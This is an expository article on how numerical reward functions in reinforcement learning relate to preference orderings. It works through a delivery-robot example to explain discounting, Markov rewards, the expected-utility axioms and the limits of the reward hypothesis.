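# Numerical reward functions and the goals they express

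## Rewards, trajectories and preference orderings

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and a training procedure adjusts the agent so that it collects a larger total. The rule that produces the numbers is the reward function. A person usually writes it by hand or trains a second system to supply it, and for the purposes of training, that rule is the goal. Engineers use the method on robots, games and language models. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that maximising an expected total of reward covers everything people mean by goals and purposes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out to make this claim precise.

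Philosophers and economists describe what someone wants with a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worse to better without assigning them numbers. A good deal of mathematics deals with how numerical rewards relate to such rankings. The few terms it requires can be introduced with one example, a delivery robot in an office building.

### The robot and its surroundings

A robot collects a fragile parcel from the mail room and carries it to an office on the far side of the building. The office manager has set its reward at +1 for a delivery, −10 for a breakage, and −0.1 for each minute until the parcel arrives or breaks, which ends the run. There are two routes. The corridor takes six minutes, and the parcel always arrives intact. The ramp takes two minutes, but one time in twenty the sill at the bottom jolts the parcel to the floor and breaks it.

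An observation is what the robot's sensors report at one moment, such as its position and the condition of the parcel. An action is something the robot can do next, such as driving forward or handing the parcel over. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) starts from a finite set of observations, a finite set of actions and a fixed number of time steps. For the robot, each time step is one minute.

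A history is the record of observations and actions so far, such as the robot's record three minutes into its run down the corridor. A trajectory is the complete record of a run. Colaço Carr and colleagues give all trajectories the same length. A short run can meet this requirement if the robot then stands idle, without penalty, until the time is up.

The environment is everything outside the agent that determines what the agent observes next. Formally, it consists of a probability distribution over the first observation and a function that takes the history and the latest action and gives the probabilities of the next observation. These probabilities can depend on the whole history. For example, a robot that has driven since morning has a weaker battery and may cross the sill more slowly.

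An agent's policy takes a history and assigns a probability to each available action, so it determines how the robot would behave in every situation that could arise, including those that never do. "Always take the corridor" and "flip a coin at the mail-room door" are both policies.

Colaço Carr and colleagues apply the same definitions to a language model in conversation. The observations are the user's messages, and the actions are the model's replies. The environment is how the user tends to ask things, which may depend on the entire conversation.

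### From a policy to a lottery

The manager can choose the robot's policy but not its trajectory, which also depends on chance. In a given environment, each policy produces a probability distribution over trajectories, which decision theorists call a lottery.

Bowling and colleagues calculate the probability of a record by multiplying together, for every step, the probability that the environment produces that observation and the probability that the policy then selects that action. The coin-flipping policy chooses the ramp with probability 0.5, and the parcel survives the sill with probability 0.95. A safe delivery by the ramp therefore has probability 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475, and a breakage on the ramp has probability 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. The corridor trajectory has the remaining probability of 0.5. These three trajectories and their probabilities are the policy's lottery. The always-corridor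 policy also yields a lottery, in which a single trajectory has probability 1.

Both ingredients count. If a builder removes the sill, the ramp policy stays exactly as it was and its lottery changes.

### Return, discounting and expected return

The return of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards along it. A corridor run earns 1 for the delivery and loses 0.6 for six minutes, so its return is 0.4. A successful ramp run has a return of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and a failed one has a return of −10 − 0.2 = −10.2.

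Many systems discount, which means that later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1, shrinks each reward once for every step of delay:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ for the second, and so on. With γ = 1 there is no discounting. With γ = 0 only the first step counts. For tasks that never end, a factor below 1 has a practical use, since it keeps an endless sum of bounded rewards finite. The robot's task does end, and the manager could do without discounting, but it is instructive to see what happens if she uses it.

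| Trajectory | Probability under the corridor policy | Probability under the ramp policy | Return, γ = 1 | Return, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, delivered after 6 minutes | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.122 |
| Ramp, delivered after 2 minutes | 0 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| Ramp, broken after 2 minutes | 0 | 0.05 | −10.2 | −9.19 |

A policy leads to several possible returns, so a comparison of policies needs one figure for each. The usual figure is the expected return: multiply the return of every trajectory by its probability and add up. Without discounting, the corridor policy has an expected return of 0.4. The ramp policy has

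0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × (−10.2) = 0.76 − 0.51 = 0.25,

so the corridor comes out ahead. With γ = 0.9 the corridor policy falls to 0.122, while the ramp policy has

0.95 × 0.71 + 0.05 × (−9.19) ≈ 0.215,

and now the ramp is ahead. The manager has not touched any of her three numbers. What has changed is the weight of a delivery in the sixth minute, which is down to 0.59, whereas a delivery in the second minute still counts for 0.9. (The switch happens somewhere between γ = 0.94 and γ = 0.95.) Programmers often treat the discount factor as a technical setting, but it can decide which behaviour counts as best, and it belongs to the objective as much as the −10 does. Bowling and colleagues treat it that way, and they also let it vary from one step to the next.

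### Markov rewards

The robot's reward for any minute depends only on what happened in that minute, whether the parcel changed hands, the parcel broke, or the robot was still on its way. Bowling and colleagues call a reward Markov when it depends only on the agent's most recent experience. The name comes from the mathematician Andrey Markov, who studied processes whose next step depends only on the present state.

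Suppose the manager now gives +1 for a delivery only if the robot stopped at reception on the way to have the parcel logged. Two runs can then end with the same observation and action but earn different rewards, so the reward depends on the history and is no longer Markov. It would be Markov again if reception put a sticker on each logged parcel and the robot's camera showed the sticker. Whether a reward is Markov therefore depends partly on what the observations contain.

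Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that Markov rewards fit a wide range of existing algorithms because they suit dynamic programming, a family of methods that find good behaviour by working backwards from later situations to earlier ones. By contrast, a reward that may depend on the whole history can, in general, require a complete memory of the past. Bowling and colleagues note that an agent with limited resources, or a limited observer handing out the rewards, may be unable to compute such a reward.

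### Preference relations

The manager may have views about deliveries without ever having assigned them a score.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a person's subjective comparison of one thing with another. Logicians usually start with a single relation, "at least as good as", written A ≽ B, and use it to define strict preference and indifference. A person strictly prefers A to B if A is at least as good as B but B is not at least as good as A, and is indifferent between them if each is at least as good as the other.

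The manager compares lotteries, such as a guaranteed delivery in six minutes and a delivery in two minutes with a one-in-twenty chance of a broken parcel. She can form a preference between them without doing any arithmetic, and her preference need not refer to the building. According to Bowling and colleagues, a goal ranks possible records of experience, and the environment then limits which of them can happen.

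A preference relation is total (philosophers also say "complete") if it compares every pair of options, meaning that for any A and B, A is at least as good as B, B is at least as good as A, or both. Many real preferences are not total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who cannot say whether it would be worse to lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda. More thought or information can fill some of these gaps, but others can't be filled. People don't always need to fill them, either. Someone who is choosing one of five objects and knows which is best has no reason to rank the other four.

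Bowling and colleagues distinguish a gap of this kind from indifference. Someone equally happy with an apple or a banana has made a judgement about the pair, which someone with no preference has not. Adding a small bonus to one option usually shows the difference. If the manager is indifferent between two routes, saving one minute on the first will make her prefer it. A person who cannot rank the pyramids against the panda will still be unable to rank them if somebody offers to save one extra block of stone.

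A preference relation is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. Some well-known examples of preferences violate this condition. In one, 1,000 cups of coffee stand in a row, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before it. Nobody can taste a single grain, so a drinker is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups. If indifference were transitive, she would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but she prefers one of them to the other.

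Strict preferences can also be circular. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, someone chooses between three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. They prefer box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is nicer and the other colours seem equally good. They prefer box 2 to box 3 for its green ball alone, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball alone. A manager who compared three routes by speed, noise and jolting could have circular preferences too, and "take the best route" would then give her no guidance.

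The standard argument that such circular preferences are irrational is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any exchange she likes. Starting with A, she pays a dealer to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has her original stamp and 30 cents less, and the dealer can start again. The argument assumes that she will always pay something for the next swap, whatever swaps she has already made, but a collector who notices what is happening might refuse. Still, there is a strong tradition, especially in economics, of treating transitivity as a minimum requirement of rational preference.

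A relation that is total and transitive is a full preference ordering. It ranks all lotteries from worst to best, with ties allowed, as a numerical scale would.

### The question

Abel and Ho argue that a reward of "7" means nothing by itself, and that rewards get their content from the preferences they refer to. The robot example supports this. Doubling all three of the manager's numbers, to +2, −20 and −0.2, also doubles every expected return, so the ranking of the corridor and the ramp stays the same, and so does the goal.

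The original figures do, however, commit the manager to a specific trade-off between time and breakages. Let p be the chance of a breakage on the ramp. Without discounting, the ramp policy has an expected return of 0.8 − 11p, which equals the corridor's 0.4 when p is about 3.6 per cent. Below that point the reward function ranks the ramp higher, and above it the corridor. The manager wrote −10 because breakages are bad, and she probably never considered this threshold. She may accept a one-in-thirty chance of a breakage to save four minutes if the parcels contain coffee mugs, but certainly not if they contain blood samples. She may also care about things that her three numbers leave out, such as whether the robot runs into visitors.

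Recent work focuses on the gap between numerical rewards and the goals people want them to express. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) separates a true reward, which expresses the designer's preferences and is unknown to the agent, from the proxy reward that the agent optimises. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, call a reward function human-aligned if it "faithfully reflects intended preferences over trajectories". When does a reward function rank the possible lotteries in the same order as the person whose goal it is meant to express?

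## The view that every numerical objective contains a preference ordering

That question assumes that a reward function ranks lotteries at all. Colaço Carr and colleagues state this assumption and extend it to every numerical objective, meaning any rule that gives one real number to each lottery. They write that whenever such a rule conveys the goal of a decision problem, "there is an implicit Direct Preference Process". If they are right, the office manager who typed in +1, −10 and −0.1 also ranked every pair of lotteries her robot could face, including pairs she never considered.

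### The Direct Preference Process

A Direct Preference Process is a decision problem whose goal is a preference relation instead of a reward. It consists of a set of observations, a set of actions, a number of time steps, an environment, and a relation ≼ on lotteries over trajectories, where A ≼ B means that B is at least as good as A. Everything except the relation also appears in the delivery robot example.

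The definition places almost no restrictions on the relation, which may leave some lotteries unranked or contain cycles and need not be based on numbers. Colaço Carr and colleagues chose such a broad definition so that it would apply to the different ways people give feedback to learning systems. Some people score complete trajectories, some compare short segments, and some make comparisons that engineers use to build a reward before the agent's training starts. The definition covers all of these because it begins with the resulting order. Earlier theoretical work assumed that an underlying reward generates people's preferences, which Colaço Carr and colleagues consider unrealistic and hard to verify.

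Optimality in a Direct Preference Process is defined without reward. A policy is optimal if, from every history that can occur, it leads to a lottery at least as good as any other policy's.

### The ordering behind a performance score

The paper's illustration is the language model in conversation with a user. Suppose the developers want it to maximise a performance function φ (phi), which gives a real number to each lottery over conversations. The function then induces a preference relation:

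A ≼ B exactly when φ(A) ≤ φ(B).

Together with the messages, the replies and the user's habits, this relation makes up the Direct Preference Process that underlies the developers' problem.

Suppose the developers score each conversation from 0 to 10 for helpfulness, and φ is the average score. One policy scores 8 in nine conversations out of ten and 0 in the tenth, so its φ is 7.2. Another scores 7 every time, so its φ is 7, and the induced relation ranks it lower. If φ were instead the probability of scoring at least 5, the steady policy would rank higher, with a φ of 1 against 0.9. Developers of a model that answers questions about medicines might well want the steady policy, but choosing the average as φ would rank it below the erratic one.

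In practice the number usually comes from a reward model, a second system that developers train on people's comparisons of replies. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the optimisation step relies only on this reward model. Training therefore follows the ordering given by the reward model, which merges many people's preferences into a single function.

### What the ordering takes from the real numbers

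For any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other. If x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z. Colaço Carr and colleagues observe that the induced relation is therefore total and transitive for any function φ. A numerical objective therefore cannot reproduce the circular preferences of the person with the three boxes of ornaments.

A single number also cannot represent the preferences of a person who finds two outcomes incomparable. Bowling and colleagues mention the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on virtues such as justice and mercy, which may resist comparison. A head teacher might want software to recommend responses to misconduct, but be unable to say whether a just response is better or worse than a merciful one. A numerical objective has to score the just response higher than the merciful one, lower or the same. Equal scores would mean she is indifferent, but if she were, a slight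 improvement to the merciful response would make her prefer it, and she would still be undecided.

The head teacher need not be confused or irrational. In 1962, the economist Robert Aumann developed a theory of utility that does not require a total ordering. The software still has to recommend something, and a numerical objective lets it do so by supplying a ranking that she never gave.

Other properties, such as independence, do not carry over from the real numbers. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery never changes which of the two a person prefers. Consistency is a weaker condition that allows mixing to turn a strict preference into a tie but never to reverse it.

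Colaço Carr and colleagues separate the two conditions with a case of unacceptable risk, which can be applied to the robot. Suppose that hitting a visitor is unacceptable, and that every run without a collision has a return above −100. The manager scores a lottery by its expected return if it carries no risk of a collision. If it carries a risk q above zero, the score is −100 × e^q, where e is about 2.718. Any lottery with a risk of a collision therefore scores below every safe one, and its score falls as the risk rises.

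Without collisions, the corridor policy scores 0.4 and the ramp policy 0.25. If a coin flip instead decides whether the robot follows its policy or runs into a visitor, both resulting mixtures have q = 0.5 and score about −165. The strict preference for the corridor policy becomes a tie, so independence fails. Consistency still holds, because under this rule no mixture ever reverses a preference.

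Other numerical objectives violate consistency too. Suppose an objective counts the robot's expected number of hoots as a benefit if every possible run starts in the mail room, and as a cost otherwise. If the robot is certain to start there, one hoot scores +1 and silence scores 0, so the objective favours hooting. If both options also carry a 10 per cent chance of a silent run that starts somewhere else, one hoot scores −0.9 and silence still scores 0, so the preference reverses. Colaço Carr and colleagues use an objective of this type to prove that a numerical objective may have no optimal policy.

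### Reading the trade-offs in a reward

The manager's reward is much tamer than that, yet it still contains commitments she may not recognise. Leave time aside for a moment, and compare sending a parcel with keeping it in the mail room for a return of 0. If the chance of a breakage is p, sending the parcel has an expected return of

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−10) = 1 − 11p,

which is positive as long as p is below 1/11, or about 9 per cent. By this standard a robot that breaks one parcel in twelve is worth using.

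With time included, the reward also sets an exchange rate between breakage risk and delay. Each percentage point of breakage risk lowers the expected return by 0.11, the same amount as 66 seconds of delay. The ramp saves four minutes, which is why its threshold is 3.6 per cent.

The strangest result is that the reward function ranks an immediate breakage above a safe delivery after a long delay. If a locked door holds up the robot and it delivers the parcel intact after two hours, the return is 1 − 12 = −11. If the robot drops the parcel in the first minute, the return is −10 − 0.1 = −10.1, because a breakage ends the run and stops the time penalty. The two returns are equal when the delivery takes 111 minutes, and any later delivery ranks below the breakage. Few managers would endorse this ranking, but it follows from the manager's three numbers.

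A discount factor adds preferences about when events happen. Even with γ = 0.99, an event 100 steps away counts for only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, of its value now. A breakage at that distance counts as much as a penalty of 3.7 today, and the weight halves roughly every 69 steps. These preferences also depend on the length of a step. If an engineer shortens the robot's time step from a minute to a second and leaves γ at 0.99, a breakage 100 seconds away gets the weight of 0.37, and one 100 minutes away counts for practically nothing. To keep the old preferences, the engineer would have to raise γ to about 0.9998.

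*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) works through a similar case with a self-driving car. A safe drive has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A lottery with a 90 per cent chance of a safe drive and a 10 per cent chance of a crash has an expected return of 9 − 5 = 4, so it ranks below a certain safe drive but above staying parked. Driving ranks above parking until the risk of a crash reaches one in six. Few people would get into a car with a risk close to that, even though a penalty of 50 looks severe next to a reward of 10.

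### Rules for combining rewards

All these calculations used a rule for adding up rewards, and without one the rewards would have implied no preference. Changing the rule by discounting later rewards has already reversed the ranking of the corridor and the ramp. The same reversal can occur in runs of only two steps. Without discounting, the rewards (0, 3) total 3 and rank above (2, 0), which total 2. With γ = 0.5, (0, 3) total 1.5 and rank below (2, 0), which still total 2.

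*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) keeps the reward function fixed and replaces the discounted sum with other rules, such as a discounted maximum. Without discounting, the rewards (2, 2) rank above (3, 0) by their sum, 4 to 3, but below them by their maximum, 2 to 3. The maximum suits tasks in which only the best result counts, such as taking many photographs to get one good one. Both rules can be calculated one reward at a time. The sum adds the current reward to the discounted value of the rest, while the maximum takes the larger of the two. Because of this shared structure, standard learning algorithms can work with many such rules.

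An ordering also requires a rule for combining possible outcomes. The corridor ranked above the ramp by expected return. If the manager compares median returns instead, the ramp ranks higher, because its return is 0.8 nineteen times out of twenty and its median is therefore 0.8. If she compares only worst cases, the corridor ranks higher by a wide margin. The three rewards are the same in each comparison, so an ordering requires a rule for time and a rule for chance as well as a reward function. This is why Muslimani and colleagues always treat a reward function and its discount factor as a pair.

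### Reward as syntax, preference as meaning

Abel and Ho compare goals to language. Linguists distinguish an expression's syntax (its form and the rules for building it) from its semantics (what it means). For example, an active sentence and its passive counterpart differ in form but describe the same event. In Abel and Ho's analogy, rewards are the words of a goal, the rules for combining them across time and possible outcomes are the grammar, and the resulting values are the sentences. The meaning of a value is a preference ordering over policies. A sequence of rewards such as 2, −1, 0, 4 therefore has no meaning until someone has chosen the rules for combining them.

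Two utility functions that order everything alike therefore mean the same thing, like the manager's original and doubled rewards. When options are compared by expected utility, the only changes guaranteed to preserve the preferences are multiplying all utilities by a positive number and adding a constant to all of them, according to a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.

This applies to the utilities of whole trajectories, and it is easy to misapply to single rewards. If the manager adds 5 to the return of every trajectory, their ordering stays the same. If she instead adds 0.2 to the reward for every minute on the road, the penalty of 0.1 per minute becomes a bonus of 0.1. A safe delivery in two minutes then has a return of 1.2 and one in an hour has a return of 7, so the robot gets more reward for taking longer.

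Abel and Ho also consider whether a definition of a goal should start from rewards or from preferences. Reinforcement learning has usually started from rewards and has arguably chosen its rules for combining them to make values easy to compute. For instance, long-run averages are harder to handle than discounted totals, so an engineer may add a discount factor to simplify the calculation and thereby introduce a preference for early rewards. Starting from preferences would avoid this but raise questions about how to describe and compute them.

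They also suspect that any account of goals that relates to experience can be expressed as some kind of preference relation. This conjecture goes beyond the claim made by Colaço Carr and colleagues, which covers only goals that already have a numerical form. The parallel with language has a weakness, because people usually know what their sentences mean, whereas an engineer can write a reward function and train a robot on it without knowing most of the ordering it expresses.

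### The objection that the claim is true by definition

A sceptic may find this view empty. Colaço Carr and colleagues define the induced relation by copying the order of the real numbers onto lotteries, so every numerical objective has an ordering by definition. The same method would give a thermometer an "implicit preference" for Cairo over Oslo because it reads higher there, and nothing would follow about what anybody wants.

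This claim is mathematically correct. The paper presents it in an example, without a theorem, and the proof that the relation is total and transitive takes one line. But the thermometer is a poor comparison, because a training procedure adjusts the robot to raise its number, while nobody moves to Cairo to get a higher temperature reading.

The definition is useful because it separates how a reward function ranks lotteries from how a person ranks them, which are easy to confuse. Arithmetic gives the first ranking, as it did for the two-hour delivery, but finding the second requires asking the person or observing her choices. The induced ordering makes the robot's numbers easier to compare with the manager's wishes, because both become rankings of the same lotteries, which anyone can check pair by pair. Muslimani and colleagues build their test of reward functions on this comparison. A parent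 who would rather leave the car parked than accept a 10 per cent chance of a crash ranks that pair differently from the example reward, however reasonable the figures 10, 0 and −50 may look.

A trained agent may not follow the preference ordering in its objective. A badly trained robot can take the ramp even though its reward function ranks the corridor higher. Bowling and colleagues similarly distinguish an agent's own goals from the goals a designer has for it. A fault in the robot's behaviour can come from a reward function that doesn't match the manager's preferences, or from training that failed to optimise a good one.

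A narrower and stronger objection is that someone who writes a reward function may only want the best policy to rank first, and may have no view on how the bad ones compare. Most of the ordering would then be a by-product, and disagreements within it would be harmless. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) argues that the rest of the ranking matters because it is sometimes infeasible to train an agent to an optimal policy, and an objective that ranks the other policies correctly is then more likely to guide training well. This is persuasive for large systems, but the objection stands for small problems that an algorithm can solve exactly.

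### Four nested classes of goals

The claim is only that every numerical objective contains a preference ordering. Whether a given ordering can also be expressed as a numerical objective depends on what kind of number is allowed. The table lists four classes, each of which contains the one above it.

| Class | What determines the ordering | A goal that needs this class |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Expected return, with rewards that depend only on the latest step | Deliver quickly and avoid breakages |
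| History-based reward | Expected return, with rewards that may depend on everything so far | Deliver parcels, but only those that reception has logged |
| Any numerical objective | Any rule that gives one number to each lottery | Keep at least 95 per cent of parcels intact, with no credit for more |
| Any total ordering | Any total and transitive ranking of lotteries, with or without numbers | Put safety first, and use speed only to break ties |

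**From Markov to history-based rewards.** Suppose that in minute three the robot either stops at reception to have the parcel logged or waits in the corridor, and that in minute six it either hands the parcel over or keeps it. The camera doesn't show whether a parcel has been logged. Under plan A, half the runs include both a log entry and a delivery, and half include neither. Under plan B, half the runs include only the log entry and half only the delivery. The manager wants logged deliveries, so she prefers plan A. But a Markov reward scores each step separately, and under both plans the robot stops at reception in half the runs and delivers in half, in the same minutes, so the plans have the same expected return. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove more generally that, under a Markov reward, two lotteries have the same expected return whenever every kind of step occurs equally often in both,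 with the same weighting of time.

A history-based reward avoids this difficulty because it can match any assignment of numbers to complete trajectories. Bowling and colleagues show how to build one from any utility function on histories by making the reward at each step equal to the change in utility that the step causes. Along a trajectory, these rewards add up to the final utility minus the initial utility. If every unfinished history has a utility of 0, the whole reward comes at the last step.

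Subramani and colleagues describe the goal of making a trajectory occur with at least a certain probability, with no preference for higher probabilities. For the manager, the target is 95 per cent of parcels intact. Let φ be 1 if a lottery meets the target and 0 if it does not. Success rates of 96 and 99 per cent then rank equally, and both rank above 94 per cent.

No history-based reward produces this ordering. Suppose that runs differ only in whether the parcel survives, with a return of x if it does and y if it does not. At a success rate of p, the expected return is px + (1 − p)y. If x is greater than y, the expected return always rises with p, so 99 per cent ranks above 96. The two rates tie only if x equals y, and then 94 per cent ties with them as well.

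This objective violates independence too. If a parcel has a 2 per cent chance of disappearing before the robot sets off, the success rates of 96 and 99 per cent fall to about 94 and 97 per cent, and the tie becomes a strict preference.

**From numerical objectives to any total ordering.** Suppose the manager compares lotteries by the risk of a breakage and considers the expected delivery time only when the risks are exactly equal. This ordering is called lexicographic because it works like a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words with the same first letter. It is total and transitive, but Subramani and colleagues point out that no real-valued function can represent some orderings of this kind.

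No assignment of numbers can represent a preference that always puts lower risk first and uses speed only to break ties. At each level of risk, a fast lottery needs a higher number than a slow one, so the two numbers mark out an interval on the number line. Intervals for different levels cannot overlap, because both numbers for a safer level must be higher than both numbers for a riskier one. Every interval contains a fraction, so each level of risk would need a different fraction. But there are more possible levels of risk between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so some levels cannot be given numbers.

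Lexicographic priorities do occur outside mathematics. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) describes a single reward function as inadequate for preferences that rest on several competing objectives, and proposes a method for inferring ordered priorities from observed preferences. Its examples are from cancer treatment and organ transplantation. Doctors may not really hold to a strict order of priorities, since that would mean sacrificing any amount of the lesser good for the smallest gain in the greater one. If probabilities are rounded to whole percentage points, there are also enough numbers for a single reward function to represent a strict order.

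The four classes are only some of the ways to specify an objective. Subramani and colleagues compared 17, including logical formulas and lists of several rewards. They argue that all 17 rank policies totally and transitively, but many of them cannot be placed in a single order from least to most expressive. Five of the 17 can each express an ordering that none of the other four can. The comparison covers only policies that choose an action from the current state alone, though they report that many, but not all, of the results also hold for policies with memory. The arguments above for the 95 per cent target and the strict priorities compare lotteries directly, so they do not depend on that restriction.

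## The view that a scalar reward can express any rational goal

No expected return can express the 95 per cent target or the strict priority for safety. A defender of rewards can reply that both goals are unusual, and that a single numerical scale can represent the goal of anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions of rationality. This reply rests on a theorem from the 1940s, and more recent theorems show how far the theorem applies to rewards that arrive step by step.

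### Sutton's hypothesis and the case for it

Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004, as Taha recounts in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. He wrote that every goal or purpose can be "well thought of" as making the cumulative sum of a scalar reward as large as possible on average. A scalar is a single number. The hypothesis is about how goals can be described, so it can hold even if people don't have numbers in mind when they want something.

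The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling and colleagues point out that if this definition and Sutton's hypothesis are both right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

The hypothesis is easy to prove if a goal is a specific behaviour, with one correct action in every state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) consider this case in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. A reward of +1 for the correct action and −1 for any other makes that behaviour optimal. But the person who writes this reward must already know the correct action in every state, which leaves the agent little to work out. The reward also treats all mistakes as equally bad, so the robot gets the same −1 for pausing at a door as for dropping the parcel.

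The stronger case treats a goal as a ranking of lotteries and requires only that the ranking be rational. According to *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025), this approach has the advantages of separating the goal from the workings of the environment and giving reliable comparisons between suboptimal policies.

### The four axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found four conditions on preferences, usually called the axioms of expected utility. Four outcomes can illustrate them: a fast delivery (two minutes), a slow delivery (six minutes), no delivery (the parcel stays in the mail room) and a breakage.

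Completeness means that the preference relation is total, so the manager cannot lack a view on how two options compare. If someone offers her a choice between a slow delivery and a gamble that results in either a fast delivery or a breakage, she must prefer one or be indifferent.

Transitivity means, for example, that if she ranks a fast delivery above a slow one, and a slow one above no delivery, then she also ranks a fast delivery above no delivery.

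Independence concerns chance events that her decision does not affect. Suppose she prefers the corridor to the ramp, and then learns that on one morning in ten a fire drill will keep the robot in the mail room whichever route she has chosen. Independence requires her to still prefer the corridor. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend the axiom by imagining that chance has already settled whether there will be a drill, but nobody has announced the result. Her choice makes no difference if there is a drill, and she prefers the corridor if there isn't, so she has no reason to switch. Bowling and colleagues note that economists at first found this axiom implausible, which made many of them sceptical of the theorem.

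The manager prefers a fast delivery to a slow one, and a slow one to a breakage. Continuity requires that some gamble between a fast delivery and a breakage be exactly as good to her as a guaranteed slow delivery. The axiom therefore rules out any outcome so terrible that she would refuse even the smallest chance of it.

### How break-even points make a scale

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show how to build a utility scale from such break-even points. The best outcome, a fast delivery, has a utility of 1, and the worst, a breakage, has a utility of 0. The manager then says what chance of a fast delivery, with a breakage otherwise, would be as good as a guaranteed slow delivery. If she says 97 per cent, a slow delivery has a utility of 0.97. Likewise, if she says 94 per cent for no delivery, that outcome has a utility of 0.94.

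These answers settle comparisons that she has never considered. Take a plan with an 80 per cent chance of a slow delivery and a 20 per cent chance of none. Its expected utility is

0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.94 = 0.776 + 0.188 = 0.964.

The ramp policy, with its 5 per cent risk of a breakage, has an expected utility of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, so she should prefer the slower and less reliable plan. The calculation works because independence allows her to replace any outcome in a lottery with another that she likes equally well. Replacing the slow delivery and the failed delivery with their break-even gambles turns the plan into a 96.4 per cent chance of a fast delivery and a 3.6 per cent chance of a breakage. The ramp policy offers the same two outcomes, but with only a 95 per cent chance of the fast delivery.

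By the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, a preference relation satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on outcomes whose expected value ranks all lotteries as the relation does.

The figure of 0.97 is based on which risks the manager would accept, not on how strongly she feels about the outcomes. It can correct her original reward function, which she wrote by guesswork and which put the break-even point at about 0.964. Changing the penalty for a breakage from −10 to about −12.3 would make the function match both of her answers.

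### A reward that can depend on the past

The outcomes in the theorem can be entire histories. If the manager's preferences over lotteries of histories satisfy the four axioms, every history has a utility, and the reward at each step is again the change in utility.

Suppose she cares whether deliveries are logged. She gives a utility of 0 to a robot on its way, 3 to one that has stopped at reception to have the parcel logged, 10 to delivering a logged parcel, and 4 to delivering an unlogged one. The stop at reception then earns a reward of 3. Handing over the parcel earns 10 − 3 = 7 if reception has logged it and 4 − 0 = 4 if not. The rewards add up to 10 for the logged delivery and 4 for the unlogged one, matching her utilities. The last step may look identical to the robot in both cases, even though its reward differs.

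Bowling and colleagues conclude that at this point the hypothesis holds trivially. Colaço Carr and colleagues state that the four axioms hold for preferences over lotteries of trajectories if and only if some history-based reward expresses those preferences. Anyone who accepts the axioms as conditions of rationality, and lets the reward depend on the past, must therefore accept that a scalar reward can express any rational goal.

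The drawback is that the reward function can be very large. With 50 kinds of step and runs of ten steps, there are 50¹⁰ possible trajectories, or about 100,000 trillion, and the four axioms allow a separate utility for each. The best next action can also depend on the past. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give an example in which an agent reaches the same state by two different paths and prefers a different next move after each, without violating any of the four axioms.

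### The fifth axiom: temporal γ-indifference

A Markov reward avoids this growth by giving each kind of step one number, regardless of what came before it. It can represent only preferences in which the past does not affect how futures compare. Bowling and colleagues state this condition as a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, without mentioning rewards or utilities.

They first show that preferences alone can convey how much better one thing is than another. Suppose A is better than B by the same amount as C is better than D. In utilities,

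u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D), so u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C).

Halving both sides of the equation turns it into a comparison of two coin flips. A person with these preferences is indifferent between a fair coin that yields A or D and a fair coin that yields B or C. If the gap between A and B is only γ times the gap between C and D, the same reasoning works with biased coins that yield the first outcome in each pair with probability 1/(1+γ) and the second with probability γ/(1+γ).

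Now let t be a single step, and write t·A for that step followed by the future A. The axiom requires that, for every step t and every pair of futures A and B,

1/(1+γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1+γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) A,

where ~ means indifference. Putting t in front of two futures multiplies the difference between them by γ(t). This factor lies between 0 and 1. It may vary from one kind of step to another, but for a given step it must be the same for all pairs of futures.

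Suppose that the step has a reward of r = 2 and a factor of γ = 0.5, and that u(A) = 10 and u(B) = 4. With the step in front, the utilities are

u(t·A) = 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 and u(t·B) = 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.

The difference has shrunk from 6 to 3. The two probabilities are 1/1.5 = 2/3 and 0.5/1.5 = 1/3, so the two sides of the axiom come to

2/3 × 7 + 1/3 × 4 = 6 and 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 10 = 6.

The size of the reward makes no difference to this balance, because the step t occurs with a probability of 2/3 on both sides.

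A third future, C, shows how the axiom can fail. Suppose u(C) = 7, halfway between A and B. The axiom then requires t·C to lie halfway between t·A and t·B, at 5.5. But if t is the stop at reception and a log entry matters only in C, the manager might value t·C at 9, and no single γ(t) would fit all three futures.

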